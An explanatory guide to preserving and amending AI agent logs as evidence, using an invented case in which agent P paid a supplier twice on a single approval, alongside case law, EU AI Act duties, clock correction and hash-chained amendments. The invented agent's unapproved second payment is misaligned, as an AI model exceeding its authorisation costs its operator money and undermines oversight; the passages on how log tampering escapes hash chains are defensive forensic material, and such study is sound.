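| 4 | 15 Sept, 10:35 | T. Osei, with I. Brandt watching | Exported entries 1 to 10 from the collector with all fields | Item 2, hash 7f3a…c91e |
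| 5 | 15 Sept, 11:00 | T. Osei | Copied the local log files from machines A and B | Item 3, hash b805…62fa |
| 6 | 15 Sept, 11:15 | I. Brandt | Listed all files and hashes, and emailed the hash of the list to the outside auditor | Checkpoint e64c…0a93 |
| 7 | 15 Sept, 11:30 | I. Brandt | Moved items 1 to 3 to sealed storage and computed the hashes again | All match |
| 8 | 15 Sept, 14:00 | I. Brandt to R. Lind, investigator | Handed over a working copy of items 1 to 3 | R. Lind computed the hashes, found that all match, and signed |
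| 9 | 16 Sept, 09:10 | I. Brandt | Received the model provider's reply | Provider will hold its copy; export to follow |

Line 1 makes the log look worst, and an outsider will probably read it first. It records that for a day after the payment, four people could have edited the log without leaving a trace. Omitting this would not strengthen the log, since the other side's expert would ask about access anyway. SWGDE advises people collecting evidence to document what controls were in place to detect or prevent manipulation. The local files in item 3 help here, because changing an entry unnoticed would have required changing it on both the log collector and the machine that wrote it.

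The payment service hasn't replied by line 9, so the record shows a request that someone still has to follow up on. If the records manager makes a mistake in the custody record itself, she adds a new line and leaves the old one legible.

### Contents without their context

A custodian can keep every word of a file and still lose much of its value as evidence. This happened in the lawsuit that The New York Times, the Daily News and other publishers brought against OpenAI for training its models on their articles. In autumn 2024, OpenAI gave the publishers' lawyers two virtual machines, which are simulated computers running inside a larger one, for searching its training data for copied articles. Starting on 1 November, the lawyers and their experts spent more than 150 hours searching, according to *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit*. On 14 November,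 OpenAI engineers erased the programs and search results the publishers had stored on one of the machines.

OpenAI recovered much of the data, but not the folder structure or original file names. MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe* quotes the publishers' letter to the judge, in which they called the recovered data "unreliable" and said it could not show where OpenAI had used their articles to build its models. The lawyers and experts had to redo a week's work. The publishers had no reason to believe the erasure was intentional.

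*OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* (Yadav, 2024) also reports a different account from OpenAI's lawyers, who blamed a configuration change that the publishers had requested. They wrote that the change had removed the folder structure and some file names from a drive meant for temporary storage, and that there was no reason to think any files were actually lost. The two sides disagreed about who was at fault and how much was lost, but neither denied that the folder structure was gone.

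A search result might be a few paragraphs from an article. Its folder and file name presumably linked it to a specific search of a specific dataset. Without them, the publishers could still tell that the article appeared somewhere in the data, but not where, and they needed the location to connect the article to a model.

An ordinary spreadsheet export can do the same thing to an agent's log. Suppose the export of entry 5 drops the machine column and keeps only the time, the name P and the words "Confirms the supplier's bank account". A reader could no longer see that the entry came from machine B, where Q was running, which was a reason to doubt the name. Nobody could tell which times to correct either, because machine B's clock error affects only entries 3 to 6. The publishers could run their searches again, but a company can't repeat an agent's run, because the money has already moved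 and the model might choose different steps the second time.

Hashing each file doesn't prevent this kind of loss, because a file's hash normally covers its contents and not its name or folder. Line 6 of the custody record therefore includes a list of every file's name, location and hash, and the checkpoint covers this list.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act makes some of these steps compulsory for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, which develops or commissions the system and sells it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls. Article 26 gives the same duty to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and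 at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Six months is short for a lawsuit, and a company under a legal hold must keep the logs longer.

None of these three articles applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. They now apply to the standalone systems listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For systems built into products, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The delay was partly to give companies time to obtain the technical standards first. The European Union did not change the wording of the three articles, but it added a way to limit Articles 12 and 19 for some products whose own safety rules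 protect people equally well. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate without delay, but Article 73(6) requires it to inform the authorities before the investigation alters the AI system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's draft guidance repeats this rule, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

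Article 73(6) requires the provider to notify the authorities before altering the system, but not to wait for their permission. It does not protect the log or bind the deployer. An agent's system arguably includes the operator's instructions and the list of tools, so a provider that rewrites the instructions to see whether the fault goes away should tell the authorities first and keep the old version.

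It's less clear when this rule will start to apply in practice. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended timetable, in which Article 73 falls under the general date of 2 August 2026. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. Article 73 may therefore not bind anyone before December 2027, though providers lose little by following it now.

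Paying suppliers' invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the company in the invented example probably has no duties under any of these articles. Any duty to preserve its original logs would have to come from accounting law, its contracts or the prospect of a lawsuit.

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging events in AI systems, is nearly finished. It describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model. The vote on the draft closed on 11 February 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's page, ISS's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists it as a final draft, and the German institute's project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, already gives it the number ISO/IEC 24970:2026. The European version is planned for 14 June 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial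 intelligence*. A separate European draft on logging, written with the AI Act in mind, is planned for 30 May 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. If both European documents keep to schedule, companies will have about six months to apply them before Article 12 of the Act takes effect.

### When preserving everything costs too much

Keeping everything can be expensive, and it can harm people who have nothing to do with the dispute. On 13 May 2025, in the publishers' case against OpenAI, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ordered the company to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025). OpenAI objected in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025) that the order was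 "sweeping, unprecedented" and threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users.

OpenAI was already keeping many billions of conversations, but the court wanted the deleted ones too because the magistrate judge was concerned that people might not delete at random. She repeated this concern in a second order, *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025). She imagined a user who had found a way to get Times articles out of ChatGPT without paying, heard about the lawsuit, and asked OpenAI to delete the searches. If such users delete more often than others, the surviving conversations understate the copying, however many there are. In June 2025 the district judge called this a "permissible inference" and left the order in place, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported. The ongoing duty ended that October with an agreement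 between the two sides, the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). They were still disputing the logs in July 2026, when the publishers accused OpenAI of obstruction in a motion for sanctions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The judge's reasoning is persuasive when the dispute is about how often something happens across millions of conversations, but less so for a single incident. To investigate one payment, the records manager needs everything from that run and everything machine B logged that day, since the clock error may have affected all of it. She doesn't need every conversation the company's agents have had. If the question later becomes how often P pays without approval, a random sample of its other runs, taken before they are deleted, could give a reasonable estimate without keeping them all, though it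 would probably miss any particular payment.

Guttman and colleagues suggest choosing storage by how long the evidence has to last, what the storage costs, and how likely anyone is to need to retrieve the data. Archival cloud storage typically has a retrieval fee, so it suits the sealed copy, which people should rarely open, but not the working copy.

Entry 2 is harder, because the sealed copy has to include the access token and the customer's home address. The company can cancel the token the same day, which makes the logged copy useless to a thief without changing the log. The address will still be sensitive, so the best the company can do at this stage is encrypt the sealed copy, let only two or three named people open it, and keep the address out of the investigators' view. Guttman and colleagues found it generally infeasible to cut material out of a full copy of a disk. They recommend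 excluding the material from the analysis and putting a note wherever someone could obtain a copy. The customer may also have a right to ask for erasure, and a legal hold does not automatically override that right.

A hold should also have a review date, because people tend to forget holds without one, and the address then stays in storage for years. If no law sets a retention period, Guttman and colleagues recommend keeping evidence for a fixed period after the case and any appeals have ended. When that period ends, the records manager lifts the hold, lets ordinary deletion resume, and enters both in the custody record.

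## Establishing what the entry should have said

R. Lind, the investigator in the invented case, has a working copy of the log and four doubts about it. Machine B's clock looks fast, entries 7 and 8 look like one payment logged twice, entry 5 seems to name the wrong agent, and nothing covers the ninety seconds before entry 9. *SoK* (Breitinger, Studiawan and Hargreaves, 2025), a review of how forensic examiners rebuild past events from digital traces, describes examiners as constructing several explanations and ruling out those that conflict with the evidence. It counts finding gaps and inconsistencies as part of the job, even when nobody can fill or correct them. Lind therefore writes down an alternative to each proposed correction before looking for support. For example, machine B's clock may have been right and the approval may really have come late.

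### Sources that can check each other

A second record supports a correction only if that record could have contradicted it. The company can find the payment in the collector's database, on a dashboard, in a weekly compliance report and in a backup. These are not independent, because all of them take their data from the collector. An error there would appear in every one, so their agreement adds no evidence. The local files on machines A and B are a little better, because the machines wrote them before the collector received anything, but the same logging code produced both versions. The bank's statement is much better, because the bank uses its own software and clock, and nobody at the company can edit its records.

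Sources also differ in what they can prove.

| Source | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | How often money left the account, and when | Which agent asked for the payment |
| Payment service or other tool provider | Which requests arrived and what it replied | Whether the agent received the reply |
| Model provider | What text the model received and wrote | Whether a tool then acted on that text |
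| Operating system and network records | Which program ran and what it connected to | What task the program was serving |
| The human approver | What she believed she was approving | The exact second at which she clicked |

*EnvOS* (2026), which describes a system for auditing agents that operate computers, points out that a server's access log can show that the server returned a value without proving that the value was shown to the agent. Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, separate what an agent's software reported from what was observed on the machine. A logged command does not prove that the command ran, and a network connection does not by itself identify the agent responsible for it.

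Forensic examiners can rate the strength of evidence on Casey's C-Scale, which considers how many independent sources agree and how hard they are to tamper with. In *Was the clock correct?*, Vanini, Hargreaves and colleagues (2024) also rate the evidence for the rival explanation. For a computer whose clock they had deliberately set back, they rated the evidence for a slow clock as very strong and the evidence for a correct clock as extremely weak. Rating both is useful even without the scale, because evidence that fits a proposed correction may fit the rival explanation just as well.

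### Correcting machine B's clock

Wrong clocks are an old problem. *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a review of how intrusion detectors reason about time, cites a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers which found that only about 74% were within ten seconds of a reference clock. Automatic synchronisation has presumably made clocks more accurate since then, but it can fail on a machine without anyone noticing.

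To measure machine B's error, Lind looks in the local files for events that both machines recorded. There are three.

| Event | Time on machine A | Time on machine B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sends the invoice to B | 09:13:11 | 09:20:03 | 412 seconds |
| B returns the result of the account check to A | 09:13:34 | 09:20:25 | 411 seconds |
| A tests whether B is still running | 09:14:20 | 09:21:13 | 413 seconds |

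The differences vary because messages take time to travel and both machines round to whole seconds. Travel time makes the difference too large when A sends and too small when B sends, so messages in both directions help. Lind takes the middle value, 412 seconds, plus or minus one second.

Subtracting 412 seconds (6 minutes and 52 seconds) from machine B's times moves entries 3, 4 and 5 to 09:13:12, 09:13:20 and 09:13:31. The approval in entry 6 moves from 09:20:40 to 09:13:48. Machine A recorded the first payment at 09:14:07, so the approval came 19 seconds before it. In the uncorrected log, the approval appears after both payment entries.

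Heinzl and Nissl's condition for trusting such an order is that the two times differ by more than the sum of the possible clock errors. The correction could be off by one second and machine A's clock, on a generous estimate, by another. The sum is two seconds, well below the 19 seconds between the corrected times. Lind can also check how wrong the correction would have to be to change the order. The approval precedes the payment as long as machine B's clock was more than 393 seconds fast, and the lowest of the three measurements is 411 seconds. If the corrected times had been only one second apart, the finding should have been that the order is unknown.

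The three shared events compare B only with A, which is enough to put the approval and the payment in order. To state the actual time of day, Lind also needs to know that A's clock was right. Vanini and colleagues call a trace that has both the machine's own time and a time from a reliable outside source a "time anchor". The bank's record is one. It has the first debit at 09:14:08, one second after entry 7, so machine A's clock was close to correct. (Vanini and colleagues define clock skew as outside time minus machine time, so in their notation machine B's skew is −412 seconds.)

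To test anchors, they set a Windows computer's clock back by about three hours, ran a Google search and examined the browser's files. Web servers include their own time in their replies, and some web addresses also contain a time. Comparing these times with the computer's showed that its clock was 2 hours and 54 or 55 minutes slow, which was close to the true error. But when someone refreshed a page, the browser reused the address with the old time in it, which could look like a clock error. The times in some stored replies were hours or days off even on a computer whose clock was right. An agent's tools often reply over the web, so their replies are a good place to look for anchors, but Lind should use several and find out what each time means.

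Vanini and colleagues also warn against assuming that a clock was right because anchors on either side of an event look right. Someone could set a clock back, do something, and set it forward again, and the event would still appear to fall between the two anchors. Investigators can look for signs that the clock jumped, such as a system message about a time change, entries out of sequence, or an irregular interval between synchronisations. Machine B's system messages contain no time change for that day, and its entries are in sequence. The photograph from the next morning shows the machine's clock 413 seconds ahead of the public time service. This evidence fits a steady error much better than a clock that jumped twice in a minute.

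### When the correction favours the operator

The corrected time clears the company of making the first payment without approval, and most of the evidence for it comes from the company's own machines. That doesn't make the correction less likely to be true, but people tend to stop looking when they reach an answer they like, and four engineers could have edited the collector's entries before the records manager sealed a copy. Heinzl and Nissl point out that a forged sequence of times can be perfectly consistent. A correction in the operator's favour therefore needs at least one source that the operator does not control, and a serious attempt to fit the rival explanation to the evidence.

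The order in which entries reached the collector is some help. Dreier, Vanini and colleagues call such clues implicit timing information, meaning information about time that isn't a timestamp. The approval arrived as number 6 and the first payment as number 7. If machine B's clock had been right, the approval would have come 6 minutes and 33 seconds after the payment, and machine A would have had to hold its payment entry back for longer than that.

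How much the arrival order proves depends on buffering, the practice of storing entries briefly and sending them in batches. Machine A sends its entries every five seconds, and its network records show no lost connection that morning, so a delay of more than six minutes is very hard to explain. But buffering could explain a delay of three seconds, so the arrival order cannot exclude an approval that came three seconds after the payment. Excluding that requires the shared events. If machine A could buffer entries for ten minutes, as some systems do when a connection fails, the arrival order would prove almost nothing.

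The outside source is the model provider's export, which records sub-agent Q's last request at 09:13:30 by the provider's clock. Machine B's local file records the same request at 09:20:22, again a difference of 412 seconds. Lind can now state that the approval came at 09:13:48, give or take a second, provided that machine B's clock did not jump between the events used to measure its offset. The evidence for this finding is strong, and the evidence for a late approval is very weak.

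### Two entries, two payments

The purchasing team wants the company to delete entry 8 as a duplicate. It matches entry 7 except for the time, and the staff remember an earlier export that repeated lines. Their explanation is reasonable, since machines sometimes resend log entries.

But a resent entry would normally keep the time of the original event, and these two are two seconds apart. Lind finds both entries in machine A's local file, which rules out an error in the export. The payment service's records contain two requests with different request numbers, and the bank shows two debits of 48,200 euros, at 09:14:08 and 09:14:10. P paid the supplier twice, a total of 96,400 euros, on an approval for one payment, and deleting entry 8 would have removed the incident from the log.

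Both entries are accurate, so there is nothing to amend.

In cases like this, it helps to count events separately from the pieces of evidence for them, as Wong and Chen's system for tracing agents does. Seventeen recorded openings of a file can count as seventeen events, but if the records are all copies of one identified event, they count as one. The system merges two records only when a shared identifier ties them to the same occurrence, not merely because their content matches. For payments, that identifier would be the number of the tool call or of the request to the payment service.

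A single debit would not have proved that P tried to pay only once, because many payment services refuse a second identical request to protect customers from double payment. If P did try twice, entry 8 would record a real attempt, which an investigator would want to know about. The company should treat entry 8 as a duplicate only if machine A's file and the payment service's records both show one call.

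### The wrong name in entry 5

Entry 5 names P as the agent that confirmed the supplier's bank account. The logging software took that name from the login, which P and Q share, so Lind needs other evidence of which agent used it.

The company's credential server records a request with P's login from machine B's network address at 09:13:31, although P ran only on machine A. Machine B's process records (the operating system's list of programs that started and stopped) show that Q was the only agent program running at the time and that it connected to the account-checking service. The model provider's export contains the output in which Q asked for the check, with the same tool-call number as entry 5. The tool-call number is the best evidence because it identifies the call itself, while the other records show only that Q was running on the machine that sent the request.

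Without a shared number, investigators often match an agent's action to a program by time. Wong and Chen consider this unsafe when several agents work at once, and they argue that a false attribution can do more damage than an explicit "unknown". Their tool links a command to a program only if exactly one observed program fits, and labels the link as inferred. In tests, the tool correctly made no link when two programs fit. But when the evidence for the right program was missing, it sometimes linked the command to a wrong program that was the only one that fit. An observer that checks only at intervals can miss programs that start and stop quickly. Closer observation slows execution, and even the portable version of the tool increased running time by a median of 62% to 409% in three test workloads.

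If machine B had been running two sub-agents with P's login, and no tool-call number had survived, Lind could not have named Q. The evidence would have shown only that an unidentified agent on machine B made the check with P's login. That would still be worth recording, because it clears P.

### The ninety missing seconds

The log has nothing between the second payment at 09:14:09 and 09:15:39, when P marks the invoice as paid. To fill the gap, Lind needs sources that kept recording during that time.

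To test what such a search can find, Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, installed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, on a test computer, gave it tasks, and compared the disk before and after each one. The richest source was the session transcript, which pairs every tool call with its result by a shared number. A separate running log contains many of the same numbers, so a call missing from one may survive in the other. A call that appears in the log but not in the transcript can also be a sign of tampering. Deleting a session only renames its transcript, so the text remains on the disk, but OpenClaw deletes running log files older than 24 hours. If agent P had worked the same way, the copy that the security engineer made at 11:00 the next day could have come too late to capture the running log.

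Some information is never saved to disk. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw doesn't store the complete text the model was given when it chose an action. Some model providers also return only a summary of the model's reasoning, so an investigator may be able to establish what an agent did during a gap in the log but not why.

Suppose the payment service's records show three status queries from machine A during the gap, each answered "processing", and the model provider's export shows one request from P at 09:15:36. Lind can reconstruct these four events and give a source for each. She cannot tell whether P or the code around it sent the queries, and she has no evidence of what happened between them. P may well have waited for the bank and then closed the invoice, but the sources don't show that it was waiting.

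A reconstruction needs a label because, once it is in the log, it looks like any other entry. Someone who reads "P queried the payment status at 09:14:20" will assume that the logging software recorded the query as it happened, and may use the entry to check the source it was reconstructed from. In a case study in *HunterAgent* (2026), an attacker had erased part of a computer's log, and a language model asked to connect the surviving events invented a direct link that was technically impossible. The researchers' tool instead proposed a chain of intermediate steps. A surviving system record supported one step. Another had no such support, and the tool marked it as an investigative lead. Human investigators also need to distinguish steps that have a source from those added only to complete the account.

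### Why rerunning the agent doesn't fill the gap

If an engineer gave P the same invoice again in a test environment where no money moves, the new run would show only what P did after paying the second time.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured how much agents vary when they repeat a task. Six models each attempted 19 tasks ten times, for 1,140 runs, using simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same request. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequence of tools scored 0.87 on average and the arguments sent to them scored 0.69. The final messages matched word for word in fewer than 5% of comparisons. When two runs differed, the first difference came within two steps in 60% of cases. Yagubyan found that the variation in arguments was mostly harmless to the result, such as a different spelling of a search. This variation matters more to an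 investigator, because a payment's amount and destination account are both arguments.

These runs used a setting that lets the model vary its choices. Turning the variation off ("temperature 0") does not guarantee identical runs. *ReFold* (2026) reports on seven agent configurations that each attempted the same 50 tasks twice at temperature 0. In six of them, between 2 and 7 tasks succeeded only in the first run, and a similar number only in the second. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that results vary because a provider processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch slightly changes the arithmetic. A model on the investigator's own machine, with one request at a time and a fixed random seed, repeated itself exactly. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that, across 8,000 runs, models averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions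 on identical inputs.

A more careful method is replay, which executes the recorded actions again instead of generating new ones with the model. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tried this on 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps for testing agents. A run passed if two replays both reproduced its printed output, database changes and test result. With the documented settings, 42 runs passed. When Liu and Lu also reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 passed.

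Most of the replay failures under the documented settings were trivial. In 25 runs, the output differed only in text about when a login token would expire, and 24 of these still produced the same database changes and test result as the original. Four other failures are more worrying because the output and test result matched the original but the contents of a phone app's database did not.

Replaying a recorded payment call on a copy of the accounts could help Lind check what the call does. Replay cannot reconstruct what happened in the ninety-second gap, because it needs recorded actions and none were recorded then.

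Reruns can provide evidence about P's tendencies. If P pays twice in 30 of 100 test runs with a slow payment service, a slow reply becomes a plausible cause of the double payment, and the company has a good reason to fix it. Lind should report this evidence separately from the log, with the number of runs, the model version and the settings.

### Recovering who wrote what without a log

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues report experiments on a worse case, in which the logs are missing and only the text that several agents produced together survives. The task is to determine which agent wrote which part.

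A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, from a list of likely ones. The method gives each agent a secret key in advance and uses it to nudge these choices slightly, which leaves a pattern that readers don't notice. An auditor who holds the keys can test which agent's pattern fits each stretch of text and find where the pattern changes.

*When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the full design and tests it on groups of four, five and six agents arranged as a chain, a star or a tree. The method assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. The overlap between the recovered and true passages was 0.81 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect, and the similarity between the recovered and true order of speakers was 0.91 to 0.95. Two general-purpose language models given only the text assigned less than a third of it correctly.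 Older methods of marking text assigned 74% to 84% correctly, so part of the new method's advantage over the language models comes from marking the text at all.

A second experiment used transcripts of failed tasks in which people had already identified the agent at fault. With the transcripts intact, three standard methods of analysis identified the right agent in 35–54% of cases. This fell to 0–4% when the researchers removed the agents' names, and rose to 22–24% when they recovered the names from the hidden patterns. When they kept the names but scrambled the boundaries between messages, the methods identified the right agent in 35–37% of cases with marked text and 25–34% with unmarked text.

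The method is an improvement, but it still identifies the wrong agent three times out of four, so an investigator cannot use it to decide who is answerable. It is better at establishing who wrote a passage than who caused a failure, and should be used only to establish authorship. It also works only if someone marked the agents' text before the incident, and heavy rewriting gradually destroys the pattern. Nian and colleagues accept that recovery can't supply fields that nobody captured, check whether an agent followed a policy, or repair a record after tampering. Nobody had marked P's and Q's text, and the ninety-second gap contains no text to test anyway.

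### When to write "unknown"

Sometimes the evidence can't establish what the entry should have said. Two events may be closer together in time than the clocks' margin of error, two programs may fit the same action, or the only system that recorded an event may have deleted the record. In these cases the correct value is "unknown", because entering the most likely candidate could replace a known error with one that readers can't detect. Gruber and Hilgert include "indeterminate" among their categories for whether a user instructed an agent to act or the agent acted on its own.

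Missing evidence must not count in anyone's favour. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a system for dividing responsibility among machines after an accident. It sorts messages into certified, suspect and missing, and expresses each participant's causal involvement as a range, which deleted messages can only widen. A company that loses the records of its agent's worst minute therefore makes the agent's involvement less certain but does not clear it. Likewise, the empty ninety seconds in the invented log should not be treated as evidence that P did nothing.

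A custodian who would rather not investigate can also record "unknown". The finding should therefore come with a list of the sources that Lind searched, those that no longer existed, and those whose owners refused or never replied, and it should be as narrow as the evidence allows. The next investigator will know where to start if the entry reads "unknown whether P or its retry code sent the three queries" rather than "events unclear".

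An investigator can still reach a finding when other parts of the record are unknown. Liu and Lu record each check as a match, a difference or unknown, and a replay with the wrong output fails their strict test even if nobody could measure its final state. Lind doesn't know what happened between 09:14:09 and 09:15:39, but she can still conclude that nobody had approved the second payment when P made it. The log contains one approval, for one payment, and an approval given during the gap would have come after both payment entries. An earlier approval could have gone unlogged, so she checks the approval system's own records for the minutes before the payment and finds only the approval already in the log.

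## Adding a correction without overwriting the original

By 21 September, R. Lind has the evidence that sub-agent Q, not agent P, confirmed the supplier's bank account. Entry 5 of the log still names P. She corrects the log by leaving that entry unchanged and adding an eleventh entry, an amendment that refers back to entry 5.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds that most agents use a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite, and recommends storage that accepts only new entries or exposes changes to old ones. A company can add corrections to a simple log file, but anyone who can edit the file can change the corrections too.

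### Writing the amendment

Lind first compares entry 5 in the live log with the sealed copy from 15 September. If they differ, someone has changed the entry since then, and she has to investigate the change before correcting anything. She then drafts the amendment, an approver from outside the purchasing team reviews the evidence, and the collector adds the amendment at the end of the log.

| Field | Amendment to entry 5 |
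|---|---|
| Entry number and kind | 11, amendment |
| Original entry | 5 |
| Hash of the original entry | 3d08…b7e2 |
| Field concerned | Agent |
| Old value | P |
| New value | Q |
| Grounds | The tool-call number in entry 5 matches Q's request in the model provider's export (item 4). Machine B's process records (item 5) show no other agent program running. |
| Confidence | Evidence for Q very strong, evidence for P very weak |
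| Time of the event | 14 September 2026, 09:20:23 by machine B's clock |
| Author | R. Lind, investigator |
| Approver | M. Sorel, internal audit |
| Time of writing | 21 September 2026, 10:12:00 |

The hash and the old value guard against amending the wrong entry. *From OCR to Analysis* (2026) uses a similar check for corrections to scanned texts. Each correction identifies the version of the text it applies to and includes the words it replaces, which must match that version. If Lind typed "6" instead of "5" as the original entry, the collector would find the human approver in entry 6 instead of P and reject the amendment.

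The grounds for a correction cite sealed evidence by its number in the custody record, so that a later reader can find it. Grounds such as "corrected after investigation" would be useless to someone who doubts the investigation. The new value can be "unknown", with the same fields filled in.

Designers differ on where to put the link between an original and its correction. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared collection of AI test results, proposes adding a corrected record and marking the original with the new record's identifier. Anyone who opens the original then sees that a correction exists, but the mark changes the original, which would look like tampering in a log protected by hashes. *PROJECTMEM* (2026), a log for coding agents, puts the reference only in the new entry. It also rejects references to entries that don't exist yet, so two entries can never replace each other. Putting the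 reference only in the new entry is better for evidence because it leaves the original unchanged, and the log viewer can still look up the amendment and show a mark next to entry 5.

The time on entry 5 is also wrong, but Lind corrects it separately because the two corrections have different grounds, and a later finding could overturn only one of them. Entry 12 corrects the times on entries 3 to 6 together because the errors share one cause. It lists each entry's hash, old time and new time.

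### Amendments, annotations, reconstructions and withdrawals

Lind adds four entries to the log that day.

| Entry | Kind | What it concerns | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Amendment | The agent in entry 5 | Q, not P |
| 12 | Amendment | The times on entries 3 to 6 | 412 seconds earlier, give or take one |
| 13 | Annotation | Entries 7 and 8 | Two separate payments; the approval in entry 6 covers one |
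| 14 | Reconstruction | The gap before entry 9 | P sent its model a request at 09:15:36, according to the provider's export |

The software handles each kind of entry differently. An amendment changes the value that readers see by default. An annotation leaves that value unchanged, which is right for entries 7 and 8 because both are accurate. A reconstruction adds an event that the log never recorded, so it has no original entry to refer to and must name its source instead.

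A withdrawal marks an earlier entry as unreliable without replacing it. Suppose the model provider writes in October that the request at 09:15:36 belonged to another customer. Lind would add an entry that withdraws entry 14 and gives the reason, and the log viewer would stop showing the request as an event. The text of entry 14 would stay in the log, because someone may already have used it. *Every Eval Ever* similarly flags faulty test results with a brief reason and keeps them so that others can still reproduce earlier analyses.

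Withdrawing an amendment is riskier because it restores the original value. If the evidence for Q proved unreliable, withdrawing entry 11 would make P the recorded value again, although nothing supports P either. A new amendment with the value "unknown" would be more accurate.

### What the log showed on a given date

Every amended record needs both the time the event happened and the time the amended version entered the log. Q checked the bank account on 14 September, but Q's name didn't appear in the log until 21 September. Database designers call records with both times "bitemporal".

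Some systems can manage with only event times. *LEDGER* (2026), which tracks facts in an agent's memory, stores the time of the event that introduced a fact and the time of the event that replaced it. In its replayed sessions, the memory records each fact at the time of the event, so a separate recording time would add nothing. But corrections to a log typically come days or months after the event, so the log needs both an event time and a recording time.

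Software reconstructs what the log showed on a given date by taking only the entries written by then and applying the amendments among them that no one had yet withdrawn.

| Question about 14 September | Log as of 16 September | Log as of 22 September |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent confirmed the bank account? | P | Q |
| When did the human approve the payment? | 09:20:40 | 09:13:48 |
| Did the approval come before the first payment? | No | Yes |

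An investigator needs the right-hand column for the better account of the payment and the left-hand column to understand why a manager might have suspended P on 16 September.

The collector should record the time of writing by stamping each entry as it arrives, because the author could type any date. The company also controls the collector's clock, so an outsider will want checkpoints, which limit backdating without depending on the company.

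### Linking the entries with hashes

A hash chain makes each entry's hash depend on all the entries before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is entry i, H is the hash function, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. h(1) covers entry 1, h(2) covers entries 1 and 2, and h(10) covers all ten. The invented company's collector didn't chain its entries, but suppose the records manager computed a chain from the sealed copy on 15 September and emailed h(10) to the outside auditor as a further checkpoint. The chain would protect the ten entries from that day on, but not on the day before.

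If an engineer now overwrites P with Q in entry 5, the first four hashes stay the same, but h(5) changes. Each later hash depends on the one before it, so h(6) through h(10) change too. The engineer could recompute all six hashes to make the chain consistent again. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system that controls what agents may do and logs its decisions, acknowledges that if someone with enough access rewrites the whole log, only a hash kept elsewhere can reveal it. Here, the auditor can detect the change because the old h(10) they hold no longer matches the one in the log.

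If the collector adds the correction as entry 11 instead of overwriting the original entry, it computes h(11) from h(10) and the new entry. The first ten hashes don't change, so the auditor's checkpoint still matches. The auditor can then distinguish the correction from tampering, which wouldn't be possible if the collector had made the same correction by overwriting.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) measures what a hash chain detects when someone tampers with a log of 10,000 entries. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions tested. It missed them at the last entry because no later hash depended on that entry. The chain also failed to detect forks, in which someone keeps two versions of a log and shows them to different people, because each version is consistent on its own. Comparing the versions with checkpoints on a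 public blockchain exposed every fork.

This gap matters for corrections because a new amendment always starts as the last entry. The records manager therefore emails the auditor a new checkpoint as soon as entries 11 to 14 are in the log. The two emails also limit backdating. The log had ten entries on 15 September, so nobody can later claim that it named Q by then.

An email is enough here because both sides accept the auditor. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a public blockchain worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute never agreed on someone neutral to hold the checkpoints. They put the cost at about $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a cheaper type of blockchain, with one checkpoint per 100 entries.

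Everyone who checks a chain also has to compute the hashes from the same bytes. If two programs store the same entry with its fields in a different order, the hashes will differ even though nobody changed anything. Audit formats therefore prescribe one standard way of writing an entry. However, *PALA-1* (Sparysh and Verteletskyi, 2026) points out that a common standard for this rounds very large numbers, including times in nanoseconds.

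### Proofs for long logs

A long chain is slow to check. To confirm that an entry belongs to the log a checkpoint was taken from, an auditor has to process every entry between the two. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimated that this might take 800 megabytes of data for a random entry in a log of 80 million entries. The paper's own method needed 3 kilobytes.

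In a Merkle tree, a program hashes each log entry, then hashes those results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains. This last hash, the root, depends on every entry, so it can serve as a checkpoint for the whole log.

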